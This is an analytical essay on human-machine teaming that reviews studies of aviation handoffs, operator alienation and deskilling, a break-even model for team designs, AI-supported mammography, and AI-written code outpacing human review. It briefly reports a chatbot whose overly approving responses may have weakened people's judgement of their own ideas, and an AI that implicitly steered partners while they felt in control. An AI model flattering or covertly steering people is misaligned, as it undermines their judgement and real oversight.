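Voluntary handoffs raised understanding from about 0.64 to 0.84. They also lowered perception from 0.64 to about 0.56, perhaps because deciding about handoffs took attention away from the instruments. Both differences in the aviators' answers were statistically significant, but their ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between the designs, which is another reason to test operators' awareness directly.

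The gain in understanding may be narrower than it sounds. One question was which tasks the machine had done in the previous round, which is easier to remember for people who chose the handoffs themselves. That knowledge is still useful. The crew of Asiana flight 214 lacked it when they wrongly believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed. But having it does not show that the aviators understood the fuel system or the radio traffic any better.

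### Should the machine hide its reasoning?

The Army report recommends voluntary handoffs with opaque displays as the default. Its summary says that transparent displays increased workload and that opaque ones improved both understanding and anticipation. The table above supports only the claim about understanding, which averaged 0.78 with the opaque display and 0.70 with the transparent one. Anticipation was higher with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.29 for the opaque one.

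The workload claim has a similar problem. The aviators rated their workload between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions, so the claim rests mainly on two performance measures, for multitasking and for responding to the lights. Vogl and colleagues say they reversed the sign of these scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. Changing the signs back gives a multitasking score of about 0.80 with the transparent display and 0.63 with the opaque one. The score for the lights is also slightly better with the transparent display. Unless the signs in the published table are wrong, the extra panel improved performance on both measures.

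The experiment isn't good evidence for transparency either. One question about anticipation was how many seconds remained until the next workload questionnaire, which has little to do with flying. The transparent panel also gave the aviators some influence over the software, so any benefit could have come from that influence. The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger because the effect on understanding was large and is reported consistently in the report's text and table.

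The report also credits voluntary handoffs with improving trust, based largely on where the aviators looked. While the machine was managing the fuel, they spent about 13% of their viewing time on that task with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues treat less looking as more trust, but it could just as well be complacency, since automation that scores about 80% is worth checking. The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Treating less looking as a success also makes it hard to use the same data to show that operators stayed in the loop.

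They may not have had much chance to leave it, because the automation appears to have been in use for only about 6 to 15% of the time on average, depending on the condition. An airline pilot, by contrast, may watch an autopilot for hours.

### Keeping operators in practice

The Army software returned a task when the aviator had capacity to spare. A system could also return tasks to keep the operator in practice. Kaber and Endsley (2004) found that the level of automation and the time spent under it have different effects, which suggests that designers should set them separately. For example, an airline could keep a high level of automation for most of a flight and schedule short periods without it.

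A pilot who makes 300 flights a year and spends ten minutes of each working out the route without the flight management computer would get 50 hours of practice a year. The pilot would have to do the thinking, since navigation was the weak point of the pilots in Casner's simulator. The practice would also have to happen in a quiet part of the flight, with the computer still checking for serious errors. The Army experiment can't show whether such a scheme would work, because its four ten-minute blocks were too short to show whether people keep or lose skill.

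Operators who can choose which tasks to hand over may give up the ones they find hardest, which are often the ones they most need to practise. In the Army study, radio scores averaged 69 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones. But the scores seem to include the machine's work, so an aviator who was poor at the radio could have raised the score by handing it to the machine. Giving operators as much choice as possible may therefore reduce alienation while letting some skills decay.

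One option is for the machine to do less as the operator improves. The review describes a game experiment in which Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023) varied how much influence an AI teammate had. Participants got better at the task, the AI's relative influence fell, and participants wanted it to leave them room to learn. This suggests that an AI teammate need not stop people from learning. Researchers would have to test participants without the AI to find out how much of the improvement was their own.

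### Do operators always want more control?

Kohn's survey linked alienation to a lack of control over the work process, so giving operators more decisions looks like a natural remedy. But in an experiment by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), an AI decided which work to pass to a person. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that this delegation improved people's performance and their satisfaction with the task.

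The proposed mechanism is self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task well. Suppose a clerk sorting 100 photographs alone would get 70 right. An AI instead sorts 60 and passes on 40 that suit the clerk's strengths. The clerk gets 36 of those right, so their success rate rises from 70% to 90% without any change in ability, and the work probably feels better. Westphal, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) continued this research. According to the review, assigning work to fit people's skills can improve accuracy and satisfaction, and less skilled people benefit.

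The link between self-efficacy and satisfaction is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign self-efficacy. People who felt more capable may have been more satisfied for some other reason, such as getting easier cases. If people were satisfied because their cases were easy, satisfaction could fall once the AI learns to handle those too and leaves people only the hard ones.

People seem to want more authority when a decision is moral. Van den Bosch, van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) simulated pandemic triage, in which teams decided which patients received care. According to the review, people felt more engaged and in control when they made the decisions with the AI's advice, or chose which cases to give it, than when it handled everything. They also felt less moral pressure under full automation, which Kargarnovin and colleagues interpret as disengagement from the ethical stakes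 rather than relief from work.

These findings are compatible if people's preferences depend on the task. A person may be happy for software to decide which photographs to pass on but not which patients to treat. Other research cited in the review fits this pattern. People tend to accept automation of routine, structured work and resist it for decisions that need judgement. When responding to cyberattacks, people accepted more autonomy in the routine phases but preferred less in later phases, when the consequences were more serious.

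People also care about control for reasons other than the task. As an AI takes on more responsibility, people become less willing to adopt it and more worried about their jobs, even when they think it is useful. This reaction is weaker when they can override the AI, when they can see that it is competent, or when a coworker recommends it. Someone who asks to keep a task may be trying to protect their job as much as expressing a preference about how to work.

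Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) found that users might still prefer to do a task manually even when AI recommendations made it easier and faster. The review mentions the effort of checking the AI's output as one reason. On this view, people sometimes prefer manual work because they would rather do a task once than read and correct the AI's attempt.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) tested an AI that implicitly guided its human partner in a pursuit game. The guidance improved performance and strengthened people's feeling of autonomy. This looks ideal for a designer who wants to reduce estrangement, because the machine contributes more and the person still feels in charge.

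An operator who doesn't notice the machine's guidance will report a strong sense of control on a questionnaire even when the machine largely determines what happens. That may be harmless in a game, but a pilot who is legally responsible for a flight needs to know when software is influencing the route. Otherwise, feeling in control will encourage the pilot to accept responsibility for choices the software made. To avoid relying on the questionnaire alone, researchers can also record how often the operator's decisions changed the outcome.

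Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2025) found that when an AI directed the team as well as sharing information, people could see it as more transparent but feel that they had less influence. Transparency therefore does not reliably reduce alienation, since an operator may understand why the machine has assigned a tedious job and still resent doing it.

Even a modest amount of real control may help operators considerably. Blaurock, Büttgen and Schepers (2024) studied systems in which employees and an AI provide a service together. Early in use, combining transparency with simple controls over the process or outcome reduced what the review calls a "threat to meaning", especially for people new to AI. This fits Kohn's result, and simple controls are cheaper to build than a machine that can negotiate every decision.

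### A teammate in place of a colleague

Calling a machine a teammate invites comparison with human colleagues. *The "Artificial" Colleague* (Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, 2022) compared working with an AI and working with another person. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues, people often found work with the AI less meaningful and less motivating, and tended to see the AI as a subordinate even when it was capable.

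Whether this counts against team designs depends on what the machine replaces. If a company replaces one of two control-room operators with software, the remaining operator loses somebody to talk to, learn from and share the blame with. Better explanations from the software will not replace most of that. But if the operator worked alone with a silent machine, one that communicates more could improve the job. The experiment compared an AI with a person, so it can't show how a team design compares with ordinary automation.

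Seeing the AI as a subordinate isn't necessarily a problem either. A pilot should probably see a diversion planner that way. In another study in the review, people clashed with an AI agent early on, and some never got past it. Those who reached a working relationship with the agent stressed their own leadership and the chance to adapt it to themselves.

How an employer introduces an AI may also matter. Lancaster, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained people to work with an AI either as a teammate or as a tool. The teammate training led to better long-term performance and higher satisfaction. This could mean that thinking of the AI as a teammate helps, or only that the teammate training taught people more about coordinating with it. A study could separate these explanations by teaching both groups the same skills and changing only what the instructor called the AI.

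### How a team design could deepen alienation

A computer chose the cases for both Hemmer's satisfied participants and Zuboff's angry bill collectors. Skill-based delegation is at least meant to match the work to the person, unlike the collectors' system. But the collectors were used to managing their own accounts, while participants in an experiment have no such independence to lose.

A workplace could therefore adopt a delegation system that did well in experiments and still alienate its staff. Suppose a hospital's software reads most scans and sends a radiologist only the ones it can't classify. Together they may make fewer errors than either would alone, but the radiologist no longer follows a patient's case from beginning to end, and handles scans at the pace the software sends them. In Seeman's terms, that risks powerlessness and meaninglessness. It could also cause detachment, because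 someone who sees only doubtful scans gets little practice at recognising an ordinary healthy one.

Designers could reduce this risk by letting radiologists take back any scan, choose some types of case for themselves, and see what happened to the patient. The software could also send them some routine scans for practice. Each of these would take time, and a manager looking only at scans read per hour would be tempted to remove them.

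Every exchange in a negotiation with the machine also takes attention. In the Army study, voluntary handoffs had no significant effect on workload, so glancing at a coloured switch and deciding what to do seems to be a small burden. Richer exchanges can take much longer, as they did in NASA's flight-following trial.

The operator's workload grows with the number of machines. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier simulations in which one person controlled four uncrewed vehicles. Workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, particularly when the operator had to communicate. If each vehicle asked for consent once every five minutes and the operator needed 20 seconds to judge each request, four vehicles would take up 80 seconds of every five minutes.

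| Vehicles | Share of the operator's time spent on requests |
|---|---|
| 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 12 | 80% |
| 15 | 100% |

An operator with twelve vehicles is fully occupied, but mainly with approving requests. Under that pressure, the operator may stop judging each request before approving it. Rebensky and colleagues cite research by Biros and others (2004) in which high workload led people to use automation even when they didn't trust it much. The operator would then have little real control over the decisions, despite having formal control over all of them.

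Asking for consent less often has drawbacks too. In earlier drone research by Ruff and colleagues (2002), performance was better when the machine asked for consent before acting than when the operator had manual control or the machine acted unless overruled. The proposed explanation is that manual control gives operators no relief, while the power to overrule lets them slack off until it is too late. The machine should probably ask only about decisions where the operator has something to add. Having operators and the machine plan together can also reduce operators' effort, according to studies cited by Rebensky and colleagues. A good plan agreed at the start of a mission could replace many small requests later.

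### Months instead of minutes

The aviators in the Army study worked with each design for ten minutes. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that trust may change over longer use. Like Kargarnovin and colleagues, they call for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Neither the Army experiment nor the experiments described in the review compared a team design with ordinary automation while tracking operators' unaided skill or job satisfaction over months of real work.

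The evidence from real jobs does not show whether team designs keep operators engaged, skilled and in control. Okumura's three-year study of endoscopists tracked their unaided skill but did not compare different ways of sharing the work with the AI. Aulia and Lin (2025) found that remote workers who were more skilled at using AI assistants reported better teamwork with the AI, and that better teamwork was associated with greater wellbeing and engagement. Better teamwork may have made the workers more engaged, or engaged workers may have put more effort into learning the tools.

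In a fairly simple trial, a company with several similar control rooms could randomly assign half of them to voluntary handoffs and half to forced ones for a year, with the same automation in both. Every few months, the operators would run the process in a simulator without automation and try to diagnose an unexpected fault. They would also answer questions about control, meaning and boredom. The trial would need to assign whole control rooms rather than individual operators, because operators on the same shift learn from each other and would notice if their colleagues had more say over handoffs.

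It would also have to track people who quit. Suppose ten operators rate their job 3 out of 10 and another ten rate it 7, for an average of 5. If five of the unhappy ones leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to about 5.7 although no one likes the job any better.

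## Do teams keep the efficiency gains of automation?

Explaining, negotiating and asking for consent take time. Operators using a team design spend that time on every case, including the many in which the machine would have been right anyway, but recover it only when something goes wrong. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often things go wrong and how much the team features help when they do.

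### A break-even calculation

Suppose automation saves *s* minutes in a routine case, compared with doing the work by hand. In a fraction *q* of cases it meets something it cannot handle, and the operator loses *L* minutes. The average gain per case is

(1 − *q*)*s* − *qL*.

A team design takes *c* minutes of interaction in each routine case and cuts the loss to *L*′, so its average gain is

(1 − *q*)(*s* − *c*) − *qL*′.

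The team design does better than ordinary automation when

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L* − *L*′).

With invented values of *s* = 8, *L* = 792, *c* = 2 and *L*′ = 396, that threshold is 2/398, or about 0.5%.

| Cases the machine cannot handle | Ordinary automation, minutes gained per case | Team design, minutes gained per case | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 5.6 | Ordinary automation |
| 0.5% | 4.00 | 3.99 | Almost a tie |
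| 1% | 0 | 1.98 | Team design |
| 2% | −8.0 | −2.0 | Work by hand |

The team design is best only when *q* is between about 0.5% and 1.5%. Below that range the machine rarely needs help, so the two minutes are mostly wasted. Above it, the machine fails so often that people should do the work themselves.

Some team designs are never the best choice, whatever *q* is. For a useful range to exist, the share of the loss that the design prevents has to be larger than the share of the routine saving that it uses up:

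(*L* − *L*′)/*L* > *c*/*s*.

In the example, the design prevents half the loss and uses up a quarter of the saving. If the design prevented only a tenth of the loss, ordinary automation would be better up to a *q* of 1%, and manual work would be better above that.

*q* is the hardest number to estimate. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a company would need about 600 cases without a failure to be confident that *q* is under 0.5%, and even then it could be confident only about similar cases.

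The model also treats *L* as a fixed number of minutes. But some losses are deaths, and some failures happen at the same time, as they did for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Both *L* and *L*′ may grow over the years if operators lose the skill to take over. *L*′ could exceed *L* if the machine's explanations persuade people to accept bad advice.

Interaction time varies too. In NASA's flight-following trial, the team features added 37 seconds to each plan change, though participants rated their workload lower. A manager looking for savings can measure the burden of a team design, *c*, on any ordinary day, but can learn its benefit, *L* − *L*′, only after failures, and only by comparing two designs.

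### Combinations against the better of the two

Few experiments measure the quantities in this model, but many compare people, AI and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the combination performed. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

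The human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.64, so the AI usually helped people. But on average the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The paper illustrates this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
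| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, full automation would have raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The human-machine team raised it by 14, keeping about 78% of that gain. For the birds, full automation would have lowered accuracy, so there was no gain to keep, but the team was more accurate than either people or the machine alone.

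The same pattern appears across the whole set. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 but beat people alone by 0.74. People and AI together therefore seem to have kept a little under 60% of the AI's advantage over people alone (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.54)). This estimate is crude because separately pooled effect sizes do not add up exactly.

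Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, this is a problem for team designs, because organisations have most reason to automate the tasks that machines do better than people, and people's corrections are least reliable on those tasks.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing or making images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since it came from only 34 results.

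It is less clear how far this evidence applies to human-autonomy teams. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave some input and a person made the final decision. This arrangement requires no shared plan and gives the person no way to influence the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to be useful. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference to performance.

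Average accuracy can also hide the failures that a team design is meant to catch. In the break-even example, a machine that handles 99% of cases brings no net benefit, because the losses from the remaining 1% cancel the gains. If an experiment counted every case equally, that machine would look nearly perfect, and a person who caught the damaging 1% but spoiled 2% of the easy cases would appear to make the results worse.

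A newer analysis uses mostly different evidence but reaches a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and screen experiments with generative AI and extract their data. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

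Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. Explanations were also associated with a larger improvement over people alone, unlike in the earlier analysis. Both findings are exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The automated method could also have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second AI agent checked more.

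### Dividing the mammograms

Breast screening shows how much dividing the work can save. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software rated the risk in each examination and gave the radiologists decision support. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

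| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, the AI arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false positives. If standard practice is two readings per woman, that cut leaves about 1.1.

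An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, so the rate indicates how much the screening missed. In a non-inferiority trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that AI-supported screening was not worse on this rate than screening without AI by more than an agreed margin (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces it. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without.

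The gain in detection took time to become clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The benefit to patients is harder to measure than the saving in labour. In a group of about 53,000 women, the higher detection rate means about 74 more cancers found at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. The European panel takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because they were mostly small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small invasive cancer might still never have harmed the patient. If the AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, the next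 round of screening should find fewer of them in the women screened with AI.

In MASAI, the software is mainly used to assign each case to one reader or two, with some decision support added. The radiologist and the software do not plan together, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the radiologist can correct the risk rating. This limited interaction helps explain the efficiency. The software adds little interaction time because the radiologist has to look at the image anyway, and for most women it removes the second reading.

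If the software wrongly rates a cancer as low risk, the woman also loses the second radiologist who might have caught the error. Average results could hide this weakness. The interval-cancer result is good evidence that it did not increase missed cancers overall in the trial, but weaker evidence about clinics with different scanners or patients, where the software's ratings might be less accurate. The trial also compared AI support with two radiologists, not with ordinary automation, so it can't show how much efficiency a team design gives up.

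### A better player in a worse team

Mammogram reading can be divided this way because one radiologist can read an image without watching what another is doing. Other tasks require people to adjust to each other from moment to moment. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) studied one such task, a Nintendo game in which players have to collect the ingredients for a recipe.

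*When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview about the experiment, reports that 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds of a game. After the sixth round, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's automated player. In solo play, the automated player collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people did better.

Teams that received the automated player did worse than human teams, even though adding up the solo scores would give a person with the automated player 13.9 ingredients and two people 12.8. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, players on the mixed teams anticipated each other's movements less well and bumped into each other more often, and the remaining person also became less productive. Participants said they did not trust the automated players,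 even when those players earned them a higher bonus.

An earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* mentions that the researchers also brought new human players into some teams. This comparison matters because losing a familiar partner could disrupt a team no matter who replaced that partner.

The loss was especially large in the short term and in teams with low or medium skill. Highly skilled teams did not suffer, and Columbia Business School suggests that their routines made it easier to incorporate the new player. An employer who tested a machine teammate for one afternoon might therefore overestimate the long-term loss, particularly with experienced staff.

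The researchers replaced a person with a capable machine, but the game's designers had built it to play, not to announce where it was going or take instructions. It lacked most of the observability, predictability and directability that *Coactive Design* calls for. The result therefore shows what can happen when an organisation calls a machine a team member without giving it the means to coordinate, and is not evidence against human-machine teams themselves. The experiment did not test whether adding those means would have recovered the lost ingredients, or how much playing time the extra communication would have taken.

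### One person with AI or two people without

A chatbot can at least take instructions and answer questions. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested one on real product development at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The published version analyses data from 791 professionals, slightly more than the working paper.

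The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, and experts scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

| Condition | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
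|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, which would halve the labour needed for a proposal of that quality. Adding a second person to work with the AI raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations.

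The second person may have mattered more for the best proposals. Two people with AI produced a proposal in the top 10% about twice as often as one person with AI, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .061). A company that needs many decent proposals could reasonably let people work alone with the tool, but a company that makes most of its money from a few exceptional products might lose more by doing so than it saves in wages.

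AI also seems to have made people worse at judging their own ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while those with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's responses may have been too approving, or that people absorb an idea less deeply when AI helps to develop it. The ideas that the AI groups chose were still better, because they had better ideas to choose from.

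This is a small version of the detachment problem, since the person's main contribution is to judge what the machine proposes. Choosing the second-best idea in a workshop does little harm, but poorer judgement of a diversion planner's proposals could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show what the people added. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, though they may have put a lot of thought into their instructions and corrections. Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, and the experts may have rewarded the extra detail. The people with AI had received an hour of training in using the tool. The results are good evidence that AI can replace some of the benefit of a colleague in early product development, but they provide little evidence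 about how a human-AI team compares with handing the task to the AI.

### Can people review what AI agents write?

AI agents now do much larger pieces of work between human decisions. In programming, an agent can write a complete code change and submit it as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. If the agents write faster than people can review, the company has to wait, hire reviewers or review less.

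*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
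| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company met its target in the tenth month, but AI was responsible for only part of the increase. After removing changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The extra pull requests were not just the same work split into smaller pieces, because their median size nearly doubled.

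Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, but approved about twice as many without comment.

By a rough calculation, review could have limited the increase in pull requests per developer to about 13%, instead of 109%. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose to about 1.67 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had still required comments on 39% of pull requests, the same reviewing effort would have supported only 1.67 times the original volume, spread across nearly half again as many active developers. Reviewers might have found more time under such a rule, so the true limit was probably higher.

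The company therefore kept its efficiency gain largely by giving up human checking. In the break-even model, it reduced *c* and accepted an unknown change in the cost of failures. That may have been worthwhile. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures cover obvious problems that appear quickly, and can miss security holes, rare faults and code that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair two years later.

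More capable automated reviewers could make human review less necessary, but they could also miss the same faults as the agents that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model. A company could test this by inserting known faults into a sample of pull requests and comparing how many faults human and automated reviewers each catch.

Reviewing finished code is closer to supervisory control than to teamwork. The reviewer joins at the end, can approve, comment or refuse, and has to work out why the agent did what it did. In a team design, the reviewer might agree on the approach with the developer and the agent before the agent writes anything. That would take time at the start but might make the finished code much quicker to check. He and colleagues did not test this.

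### When saved minutes become fewer people

Saving operators' time does not always reduce staffing, because employers pay per person rather than per minute. If automation saves 30% of each operator's time, a control centre with 20 operators might manage with 14, but a cockpit with two pilots still needs both, because the saving amounts to only 0.6 of a pilot. If interacting with the automation uses up a third of the time saved, the control centre needs 16 operators instead of 14, while the cockpit still needs two pilots.

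Automation can also make labour less visible. Waymo's driverless taxis still rely on remote agents and roadside staff. At the software company, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. An efficiency calculation that counts only the people doing the original task omits these costs and the cost of any reserve for the worst day.

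The largest savings come from removing a whole person, and in this respect mammography can be a misleading guide to aviation. A clinic can send a difficult image to a second radiologist, and an hour's delay does not harm the patient. An airliner with one pilot at the controls has no such backup unless another pilot is on board and can wake up fully, reach the cockpit and understand the situation in time.

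How much safety the second pilot adds depends on whether both pilots make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses one warning in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same warning one time in 10,000, and removing one pilot makes missed warnings 100 times as common. If half of each pilot's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a confusing display, both will miss about one warning in 200, and removing a pilot only doubles the rate. Crews sometimes share a mistake, as the three pilots of Asiana flight 214 did.

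A machine teammate would have to detect what the remaining pilot misses to replace the second pilot's checks. Software that relied on the same faulty airspeed reading as the pilot would add little, however well it communicated. Pilots also deal with malfunctions on normal flights, so the machine would have to help during ordinary work as well as rare emergencies.

If the only pilot at the controls becomes ill, the aircraft has to fly by itself until another person can take over, possibly in conditions that its designers expected a pilot to handle.
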